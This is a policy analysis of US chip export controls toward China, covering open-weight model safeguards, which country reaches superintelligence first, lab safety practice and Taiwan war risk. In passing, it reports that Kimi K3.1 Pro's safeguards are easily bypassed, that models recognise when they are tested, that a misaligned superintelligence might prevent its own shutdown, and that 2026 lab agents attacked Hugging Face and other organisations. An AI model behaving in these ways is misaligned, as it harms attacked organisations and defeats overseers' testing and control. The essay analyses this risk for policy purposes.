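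British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block cyber misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 averaged 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The American models were tested with their outer safeguards off, so these scores measure ability, not how often the public versions would refuse. In practice, K3 may comply with more requests for help with attacks than the American models do, but it is much less capable of carrying them out.

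Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses direct requests far more often. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack but complied with nearly all of them once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Its high refusal rate is therefore little protection against anyone who tries to bypass the safeguards.

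Removing dangerous material from the training data can protect a published model better, because the model never learns the skill. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. In the company's own tests, reported by Metro Libre, the released model solved 81% of a set of hard cyber problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. The released model failed about twice as often but kept most of the ability. Someone with the missing data and enough chips could also train the published weights further to restore the lost ability.

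American open-weight models can also be trained for harmful uses once they are published. OpenAI tried to measure this risk for gpt-oss by training the model for such uses before release. If a Chinese lab ran the same test and withheld any model that failed, its open releases would be less dangerous.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal processing, alter it and see how the model's behaviour changes. They can also keep a fixed version, whereas a company can change a hosted model without telling them. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so the benefits extend beyond China.

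Outside researchers can run some tests without the weights. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, used DeepSeek's paid public interface for its October tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the group ran 34 evaluations and found the model safer than earlier versions in several of them. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which makes the results less reliable. With the weights, researchers could look for signs of that recognition inside the model.

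Open weights helped defenders more directly after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. A commercial provider could meet some of this need by giving trusted responders emergency access.

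Because developers can modify open-weight models, a safety test on the day of release can underestimate what people will do with the weights a year later. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open models with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. Within each size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones.

### When withholding weights delays misuse

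Commey offers a model for comparing these benefits with the harms. It separates three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, who can steal a similar model or distil one; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders. If a lab withholds its weights, each group has to wait for a substitute. A group that finds substitutes at an average rate of λ a year has a probability of e^(−λt) of still being without one after t years. Immediate publication therefore adds

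usefulness × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected ability at time t. The table applies this after one year. Usefulness is 1 except in the last row, where the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders.

| Average wait for a substitute | Added to sophisticated attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers 13 months, defenders 17 months | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Attackers 5 years, defenders 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
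| Attackers 6 months, defenders 2 years, attack more useful | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Withholding a model hinders sophisticated attackers most when they can't get a similar one elsewhere. If they can get one faster than defenders can, withholding mainly delays the defenders. But opportunistic attackers may have no substitute, and then publication gives them the full benefit of the model whatever the other groups do. Withholding can therefore be worthwhile even when it barely slows a foreign intelligence agency.

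A lab can also give defenders the model before publishing its weights. This works only if the defenders put protections in place before publication and before attackers find a substitute. Under Commey's baseline values, defenders with a year's head start succeed 70% of the time. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers 12 days before publishing its weights. Even if it had admitted only defenders, they would have had an 8% chance of finishing in time under the same values.

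Commey also compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders, immediate release with safeguards, and release with almost no safeguards. With the baseline values, giving defenders early access for about 1.7 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control is best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but that share ranges from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions vary. These percentages are not probabilities, because the values are illustrative and nobody has measured how quickly the groups obtain substitutes.

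A similar calculation shows how much chip scarcity would have to encourage open publication to cancel the delay from export controls. Suppose a dangerous ability reaches the public 7 months after American labs develop it if a Chinese lab publishes its model, and 19 months after if Chinese labs withhold theirs. With a 60% chance of publication, the average wait is 11.8 months. If controls delayed Chinese models by three months, both waits would lengthen by that much, and the chance of publication would have to rise from 60% to 85% to cancel that delay. The evidence doesn't point to so large an effect. But if withholding added three years to the wait instead of one, an increase of about 8 percentage points would be enough, and the present evidence cannot rule that out.

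## Deciding how much it matters which country builds superintelligence first

Much of the support for the chip controls comes from people who think it would be terrible for China to build superintelligence before the United States does. How bad that would be depends on whether the builder can control the system. If the builder can't, its nationality matters only because one country's developers may be more careful than another's, and so less likely to lose control. If the builder can, it gains enormous power, and its aims and the institutions that restrain it matter a great deal.

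### A formula for the value of being first

Suppose a world in which the builder loses control is worth 0 and the best possible outcome is worth 1. Each country has a risk of losing control if it gets there first, and a value for the world that follows if it keeps control. The gain from an American rather than a Chinese first is then

(1 − US risk) × US value − (1 − China's risk) × China's value

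If the two risks are the same, the gain from the US building superintelligence first is (1 − risk) × (US value − China's value), which shrinks as the risk grows. If the two values are the same, the gain is value × (China's risk − US risk), so it comes only from the US being more careful.

The table's US value of 0.8 and Chinese value of 0.4 are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows the most that a policy could increase risk and still be worthwhile, if it raises the American chance of being first from 70% to 80% but also makes both countries hurry.

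| Risk of losing control, for either country | Gain from an American first | Largest increase in risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 5.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.6 points |

The result also depends heavily on how bad it would be for China to succeed. With a 5% risk, someone who values a controlled Chinese superintelligence at 0.7 should accept only 1.2 more percentage points of risk to get the same policy. Someone who thinks that outcome would be as bad as losing control should accept almost 12. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. By this formula, those officials would be reasoning consistently from an extreme view of what China would do.

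Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might still fail to get it, so the survey didn't measure that risk. But the split among researchers suggests that informed people could reasonably choose different rows of the table.

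### Anthropic's fear of authoritarian power

Anthropic thinks a Chinese success would be much worse than an American one. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

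Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest, so its argument applies to any long Chinese lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner described a more final outcome in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, where he warned that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home.

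*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoid disaster, Amodei expects them to be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States needs enough AI to defend itself, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. A lead might cover only one ability, or end with the next release. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient weapons when he writes about China.

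Amodei could fairly answer that he is describing two possible bad outcomes, but they can't both be near certain. The more likely AI is to escape its builder's control, the less likely Beijing is to be able to use it against democracies. Bauschard's point about factories holds up well for a lead of a few months, but less well for superintelligence, which might design the factories too.

### Who would hold the power in the United States

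A comment on Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* argues for distrusting China because countries that become rich and militarily strong tend to become aggressive, however passive they seemed before. The same reasoning applies to the United States, and several writers fear the effects of an American monopoly on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Katzke and Futerman, warn that superintelligence could empower dictators inside the country that builds it. A president who controlled such a system would need far less cooperation from soldiers, officials and voters. Amodei shares some of this worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. His main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

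This fear lowers the US value in the formula. If there were a 25% chance that a small group captured a controlled American superintelligence, with results as bad as Chinese control, the US value would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. At a 5% risk, the gain from the US building it first would then drop from 0.38 to about 0.29. At a 50% chance of capture, the gain would be half the original 0.38.

On these numbers, the fear of American tyranny is a reason to care about who inside the United States would control the system, not a reason to want China in front. Chip rules don't affect who would control it, so courts, Congress and outside auditors would have to oversee that control.

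### If no builder can keep control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, think being first is worth almost nothing. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If the risk is 99% for both countries, the gain from the United States being first is 0.004.

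Rendall and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such fears. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing what its trainers want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The trainers can see what the model does but largely not why. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would also have reason to prevent its own shutdown, which would stop it achieving almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues consider it reckless to ignore the possibility of disaster, though they do not think disaster is certain.

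In MIRI's view, a chip rule that only changes which country is ahead has almost no value. A rule could still be very valuable if it delayed everyone or helped governments enforce a halt.

*China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that people who expect AI to escape human control should prefer China to lead. The idea comes from Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics. The reasoning is that the Chinese Communist Party is preoccupied with holding power, so it would probably see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a threat to its rule. The Party is already closely involved in AI companies, and it could place officials in them to watch for a model that resists control.

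The essay also gives the main objection, which is that officials under pressure to succeed might hide a problem or fix it superficially, as happened at Chernobyl. An employee could warn the Party in private but would probably suffer for warning the public. A reader adds that the Party might come to believe AI enforces loyalty better than people do, and its fear of losing power would then be a reason to build AI.

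When the risks are high, a small difference in care can outweigh a large difference in aims. If the American risk were 90% and the Chinese risk 80%, both countries would score 0.08 under the formula, and it would not matter who was first. If the risks were 10% and zero, the United States would score 0.32 higher. No evidence shows that the Party would be more careful, so the essay gives better reasons to doubt that an American win would be good than to prefer a Chinese one.

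### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The discussion so far assumes that China might build superintelligence first, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that it is trying to. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that American companies are racing each other to AGI, while accepting that the United States and China compete in AI more broadly.

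Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, traces how the story spread. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. These cases show that companies profit from the story, but they don't show that it is false. Transformer dates the American alarm to a real Chinese plan, published in 2017, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

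Chinese policy documents are the best support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like the end point of a race. The government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a crash programme would require.

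Investment figures support the same conclusion. *China won't win the AI race* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. Even if China's total includes $56 billion in government funding, the highest estimate the essay's author found, American private investment is still about four times as large. The essay also notes that China publicised court rulings protecting workers from replacement by AI, and turned away H200 chips to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach superintelligence would probably not have done either.

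There is evidence on the other side. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 order for China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, and a report that Beijing, for security reasons, told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In September 2026 a senior official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with America, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

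These statements show that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but it could want that without having a plan for superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American fixation on AGI with the several races China is running. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in Transformer, names races in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Chinese companies have been more ambitious than the government. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. By late 2026 some were discussing AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist described recursive self-improvement as a very plain idea. His impression is that these companies now expect human-level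 AI but not something far beyond it.

The Party's language also changed. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason both to be careful and to want to be first.

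Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up well for the Chinese government, at least until mid-2026, but less well for the companies, and the case for it is weakening. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale makes little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, the chip controls may be one reason China is not racing, and its behaviour under them is a poor guide to what it would do without them.

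The controls are worth less if China is unlikely to build superintelligence first. For example, China might have only a 5% chance of being first, which the controls would cut to 4%. If the risk of losing control of the AI were 5%, the controls would then be worth having only if they raised that risk by less than half a percentage point. Supporters can reply that the controls are insurance, because China's leaders could decide to race within a week but would need years to make up a shortage of chips. Rendall and colleagues fear instead that China will start to race because Americans insist that it already is.

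### Safety practice in the two countries

Amodei's claim that American companies are the more careful ones can be compared with what each side publishes, promises and discloses.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Leading labs publish reports on major models, including tests of dangerous abilities | By 2025, 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
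| Frontier risk frameworks | Developers write and revise their own, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in 2025; the internet regulator updates a national framework each year |
| Legal duties | No general federal law; California and New York have laws for the largest developers | Binding rules on public AI services, with much attention to political content; no general AI law |
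| Breaches by a lab's own agents in 2026 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | No comparable disclosure is publicly known |

American labs are clearly ahead on published evaluations, though the Chinese figures come from Anthropic, a competitor. The difference in frameworks is smaller. The framework proposed by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. American frameworks bind the labs that wrote them only loosely, since Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

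Concordia AI has tracked Chinese AI safety practice since 2023 in a series called *State of AI Safety in China*. The 2025 edition found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. This suggests growing interest, but papers by university researchers do not show that companies test their models before release. Concordia AI is a consultancy that works in Beijing, so it probably depends on good relations with the people it writes about.

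China has the stronger legal tools for regulating AI. The Wire China reports that ministries have been working on a general AI law since 2023, and that a 2024 Party resolution proposed a system to oversee AI security. Regulators can already keep a chatbot off the market, mainly because of what it might say, and they could use the same powers against dangerous abilities. The regulator's 2025 framework warned that AI might replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. Mint reports that the 2026 version adds deception, but these warnings do not yet require anyone to test for such risks.

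The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the claim that American labs are carefully preventing alignment risks. Amodei himself writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own incident.

The lack of known Chinese incidents does not show that Chinese labs are safer. They have less compute and so probably run fewer agents. If American labs ran six times as many agents and had four independent breaches, equally careful Chinese labs would have about 0.67 breaches on average and a 51% chance of none. Chinese labs might also have had breaches and not disclosed them. The attack counts against American practice, but OpenAI published a technical report on it and METR investigated it separately, and that openness counts in favour of American practice.

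### Tests that nobody has run

No neutral body has tested both countries' models in the same way. CAISI, which measured DeepSeek's weak safeguards, is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. Fangcun AI is Chinese. The British institute comes closest, but Britain is an American ally. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes leaves out Chinese institutions, and the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist.

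For a fair comparison, the same evaluators would need equal access to unreleased models in both countries. They would also need to count breaches per hour of agent activity and check whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. None of this data exists for China, and outsiders have only part of it for the United States.

Better figures would matter most to people who think AI is unlikely to stay under control. Suppose China's risk of losing control is 10 percentage points higher than America's. With the values used above, that difference in care is worth 0.06, while the difference in aims is worth 0.04 if the average risk is 90% and 0.36 if it is 10%. So only someone who expects AI to stay under control can favour America building it first without knowing much about Chinese testing.

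Even good tests of today's labs might not predict how they would behave if they took the lead. Some Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat looks distant because they still trail the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian similarly said that people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Chinese labs might become more careful once their own models behaved the same way. But based on Qian's other observation, they might not look for such behaviour, because they may lack the habit of evaluating effects on society.

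## Whether denying chips raises the risk of war over Taiwan

The factories that make most American AI chips are in Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. Some analysts argue that the controls make an attack more likely, because China now has less to lose if the factories stop and more to gain from denying their chips to the United States. A war over Taiwan could bring two nuclear powers into direct combat, so even a small increase in its likelihood might outweigh the benefit of extending the American lead in AI by several months.

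### What each side would lose

*How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips above 90%. The news agency Focus Taiwan, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 and that its most advanced production lines were full. Taiwan's share is smaller under a broader definition of "advanced". According to an earlier TrendForce estimate, cited by van Gerven in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, Taiwan had 68% of world capacity for chips of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, and 80% of the capacity that uses extreme ultraviolet light.

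People who call Taiwan's chip factories a "silicon shield" argue that China and the United States need them too much to risk a war that would destroy them. Asia Times reported in 2024 that China spends as much on imported chips as on oil. American AI companies depend on Taiwan even more, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the companies that supply TSMC matter more to the risk of war than TSMC does. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, which an invader could not seize. If TSMC could make chips with Taiwanese materials and machines alone, China could reach the frontier of chipmaking by seizing the factories, and so would have a reason to invade. Their peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*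 (2026), compared international crises and concluded that supply chains of this kind generally help to keep the peace. The study covers crises of every sort, so it is only indirect evidence about Taiwan.

Beijing's decision can be written as an inequality. An attack or blockade pays if

p × U + D > L + M

where

- p is the chance that it brings Taiwan under Beijing's control, and U is what that control is worth to Beijing
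- D is what China gains by denying Taiwanese chips to the United States
- L is what China loses when its own supply of Taiwanese chips stops
- M is every other cost, including casualties, sanctions, war with the United States and the lost option of acting later on better terms.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the controls lower L. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he points out that Chinese companies are learning to manage with chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, while the whole American AI industry has come to rely on TSMC. He warned in 2020, when the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, that this would weaken the deterrent. Hsu (2022) similarly warned that cutting China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin also worries that the restrictions could make an invasion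 more tempting, according to Nenni's *Ken Griffin warns U.S. faces ‘immediate Great Depression’*.

Suppose p is 50%, U is 100, D is 5, L is 10 and M is 80. The gains are 55 and the costs 90, so Beijing does not attack. If the controls cut L to 5 and raise D to 10, the gains are 60 and the costs 85. Beijing still does not attack, but the margin has shrunk from 35 to 25, so a smaller crisis could now lead it to attack. Hsu's "nothing to lose" is an exaggeration, because M would remain even if L fell to zero.

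American dependence on Taiwan comes mainly from the AI boom, and the controls did not cause it. The controls raise D by widening the compute gap, which gives China more to gain from stopping American supplies. But a United States that needs Taiwanese chips more is also more likely to defend the island, which lowers p and raises M. The lowered-cost argument is strongest for L, where there is no opposing effect.

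Controls on chipmaking equipment affect L differently from controls on chips, because they keep SMIC weak and China dependent on TSMC. Thompson therefore wants to sell China the best Nvidia chips and let Huawei use TSMC, while closing the gaps in the equipment ban. He admits that this would help Chinese AI, and the Institute for Progress's estimates for unlimited H200 sales suggest that the help could be substantial. His plan also needs cooperation from Taiwan, which has put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, and from Beijing, which has discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington did offer.

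Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade restrains a country from going to war only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If he is right, controls that Beijing considers permanent weaken this restraint more than controls it thinks might be lifted.

### Striking before being left behind

A country can also attack despite heavy immediate losses because it fears being worse off later. Thompson thinks Beijing has so far had good reason to wait, because its military and industrial advantages around Taiwan grow each year. If the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, waiting would become the riskier choice. He adds in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026) that China could destroy the factories with missiles, without invading.

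Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make this argument most fully in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They expect the United States to rely on Taiwan's chip industry until at least 2030, so an attack before then would damage American AI more than a later one. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, close to when some American executives expect AI to match human abilities. The danger would come from Chinese leaders believing they were falling irrevocably behind, whether or not they were.

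A simple calculation illustrates how strong that belief would have to be. Suppose waiting is worth 100 to Beijing if the United States never gains a decisive advantage and 10 if it does, while attacking now is worth 40. Attacking would be the better choice for Beijing only if it thought the chance of a decisive American advantage was above (100 − 40) / (100 − 10), or 67%. If an attack looked easier and was worth 70, the threshold would fall to 33%. The controls could bring Beijing closer to the threshold by making a decisive American advantage look more likely.

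Destroying TSMC's factories would stop the supply of new chips but leave the existing ones running. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world had about 14 million more H100-equivalents than China in early 2026. At the rate Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips this year, China would need about 16 years to close that gap, even if nobody else made any. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would still need just over four. An attack could keep the United States from pulling further ahead, but it would do little to stop American companies from building superintelligence with the chips they already had. Covertly sabotaging the AI projects would be more direct and would not wreck an island that Beijing wants to govern.

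The preventive motive is strongest if Chinese leaders expect the decisive advance to need several more years of new chips. If they expect it within months, an attack on the factories would come too late to stop it, and if they expect it in 20 years, they can wait.

### Why chips may matter little to Beijing

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) says China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. A companion article, *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, argues that China would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, also calls the "silicon shield" of Taiwan's chip industry a weak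 deterrent, because Beijing may accept enormous harm if it thinks it is losing any chance of unification.

In terms of the inequality, these analysts claim that U and M are far larger than L and D. That is a good reason to expect the controls to have only a small effect on the risk of war, though not zero, because even a small disadvantage could sway a government that is close to indifferent between going to war and not.

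China also has more Taiwanese chips to lose than the lowered-cost argument implies. The controls don't restrict most chips for phones, cars and computers, and TSMC makes the processors in many Chinese phones. Even in AI, ChinaTalk's median estimates are that imported, smuggled and rented chips supplied about 68% of Chinese compute, and TSMC made nearly all of those chips. Chips already in China would keep working during a war, but Chinese companies would probably lose access to rented ones immediately. If the November rule ended all renting, the share of compute from foreign chips would fall to about 50%, and China would have less to lose.

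If China did capture the factories, it probably could not run them. According to CFR, they need constant support from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Washington could cut off that support without using force. Many of the factories are also close to likely landing areas, according to GZERO Media, and Taiwan might destroy them itself. These are strong reasons to doubt that China would invade to get TSMC. They do not apply to the preventive motive, because a country that wants to deny chips to a rival only needs the factories to stop working.

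China might instead try to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry intact. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) considers how it could do so by coercion, without an invasion. The factories would survive, though their foreign suppliers might still leave.

Supporters of the controls can also argue that an American lead deters an attack, as Anthropic does in its first scenario for 2028. Better AI could help the United States find ships, direct drones and break into Chinese networks, which would lower p and raise M. But the United States gains this protection only once its forces are using the technology, and China could see that coming and have a reason to attack before then.

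### What analysts, wargames and officials add

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the fullest account of the preventive motive, but they expect political considerations to remain the main factor in Beijing's decisions. They cite a weak Chinese economy, corruption scandals in the military and the possibility that Chinese leaders think talk of human-level AI is overblown. A RAND paper on preventive attack is consistent with this view. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds that an AI race makes war more likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI. By that reasoning, Chinese leaders' growing interest in superintelligence since the summer would raise the risk more than another change in chip thresholds.

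Most public wargames about Taiwan can't show how much chips matter to Beijing, because they begin after it has decided to act. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a game in January 2023 in which China invades in 2026. In most of the 24 runs, Taiwan stayed out of Chinese control, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Those results help estimate p and M. In the AI wargame in Paris, an embargo made an invasion more likely, but only because the moderator ruled that it would.

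CSIS later ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for about ten days. A blockade could therefore shut down chip factories, which need constant power, without damaging them. China would also lose its own supply of Taiwanese chips, but Beijing could lift the blockade if its losses grew too large. The lowered-cost argument is more plausible for a blockade than for an invasion because M is smaller and L makes up more of the total.

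A survey by the same think tank suggests that specialists expect an invasion to be very damaging to China. According to Business Insider's *China doesn't have the military power to successfully invade Taiwan*, only 27% of 52 American experts agreed that China could carry out an amphibious invasion, and 96% were at least moderately confident that US forces would defend the island if China invaded within five years. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) recommend a united response by American allies, which would add to the damage.

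Official Chinese statements hardly mention chips as a reason to use force against Taiwan. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 permits force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. None of these conditions concerns chips or technology. In March 2023, after American commentators proposed destroying TSMC's factories in a war, Foreign Minister Qin Gang accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". He used the proposal as propaganda against the United States and did not present the factories as a Chinese war aim.

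In the one well-known exception, a prominent economist with government ties, rather than the government itself, called occupying TSMC's factories a top priority in any invasion, according to GZERO Media. Public statements are weak evidence either way, because a government planning to strike the factories would not announce it, and one that only wanted leverage might threaten to strike them.

### Arizona and Chinese factories

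TSMC is moving part of its production to the United States. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) reports that the company plans ten chip factories and two packaging plants in Arizona. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and until the new plants open, TSMC has to send most of its advanced Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging. An attack on Taiwan before then would therefore also cut off the supply of many chips made in Arizona.

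The new capacity will arrive slowly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that a factory takes two to three years to build and that this year's spending would mainly add supply in 2028 and 2029. TrendForce forecast that the American share of advanced capacity would rise only from 12% to 17% by 2027. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC's leading research and trial production remain in Taiwan. Trained staff are also scarce. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of TSMC, found that just 17% of his former doctoral students work for chipmakers, according to The Business Times' *Why Trump’s tech dreams are quietly crumbling*.

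Once Arizona can supply most of the chips America needs, China will gain less by stopping Taiwan's factories, so D will fall. If China is considering a preventive strike, that prospect gives it a reason to act sooner. A more self-sufficient United States might also be less willing to fight for Taiwan, which would raise p and lower M. Pham and Scholten warn that moving production home can harm peace for similar reasons.

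Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries, conversely, that TSMC's investment will draw the United States into a war. He argues that protecting chip factories is no reason to fight a nuclear power. If Washington openly adopted that view, it would change Beijing's estimate of the chance of American intervention far more than any export rule could. NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃* reports that Konrad Young, a former TSMC research director, fears an extreme case in which the United States destroys TSMC's factories in Taiwan during an invasion and relies on Arizona instead. He doubts that other countries would send troops just to protect their chip supply.

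Chinese chip production also lowers L. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. If Chinese capacity nevertheless outgrows domestic demand by 2028, as Bernstein projects, China will depend less on Taiwan whether or not the controls remain. But SMIC's advanced production relies heavily on Western machines, and a war would probably cut off the spare parts and servicing that keep them running. An attack would therefore damage China's own chip industry as well as Taiwan's, at least until Chinese toolmakers can replace the foreign ones.

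### How large the effect could be

Denying China chips probably raises the risk of war over Taiwan slightly. It clearly reduces what China would lose in a war, while the deterrent effect of a US lead in AI is less certain and comes later. The size of the increase is harder to defend than its direction.

To get a rough range, suppose the chance of a Chinese attack or blockade is 2% a year without the controls. The table adds three effects to that baseline, in percentage points a year.

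| Effect of the controls | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has fewer chips to lose | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| China fears being left behind | 0 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| The American lead deters China | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Total | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.80 |

In the middle case, chips make up 5% of the costs Beijing expects from an attack, the controls remove a third of that, and each 1% fall in costs raises the risk of war by 2%. Together, these assumptions raise a 2% risk by about 3% of its value, or 0.07 percentage points. In the high case, chips make up 10% of the costs, the controls remove half of that, and each 1% fall in costs raises the risk by 3%.

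For the preventive motive, the middle case assumes a 4% chance each year that Chinese leaders conclude a decisive American lead is close. That conclusion adds 5 percentage points to the risk of attack, and the controls are responsible for a quarter of the increase. In the high case, the yearly chance is 10%, the increase is 10 percentage points, and the controls are responsible for half of it. Deterrence cuts the original risk by 10% in the low case, 2% in the middle case and nothing in the high case.

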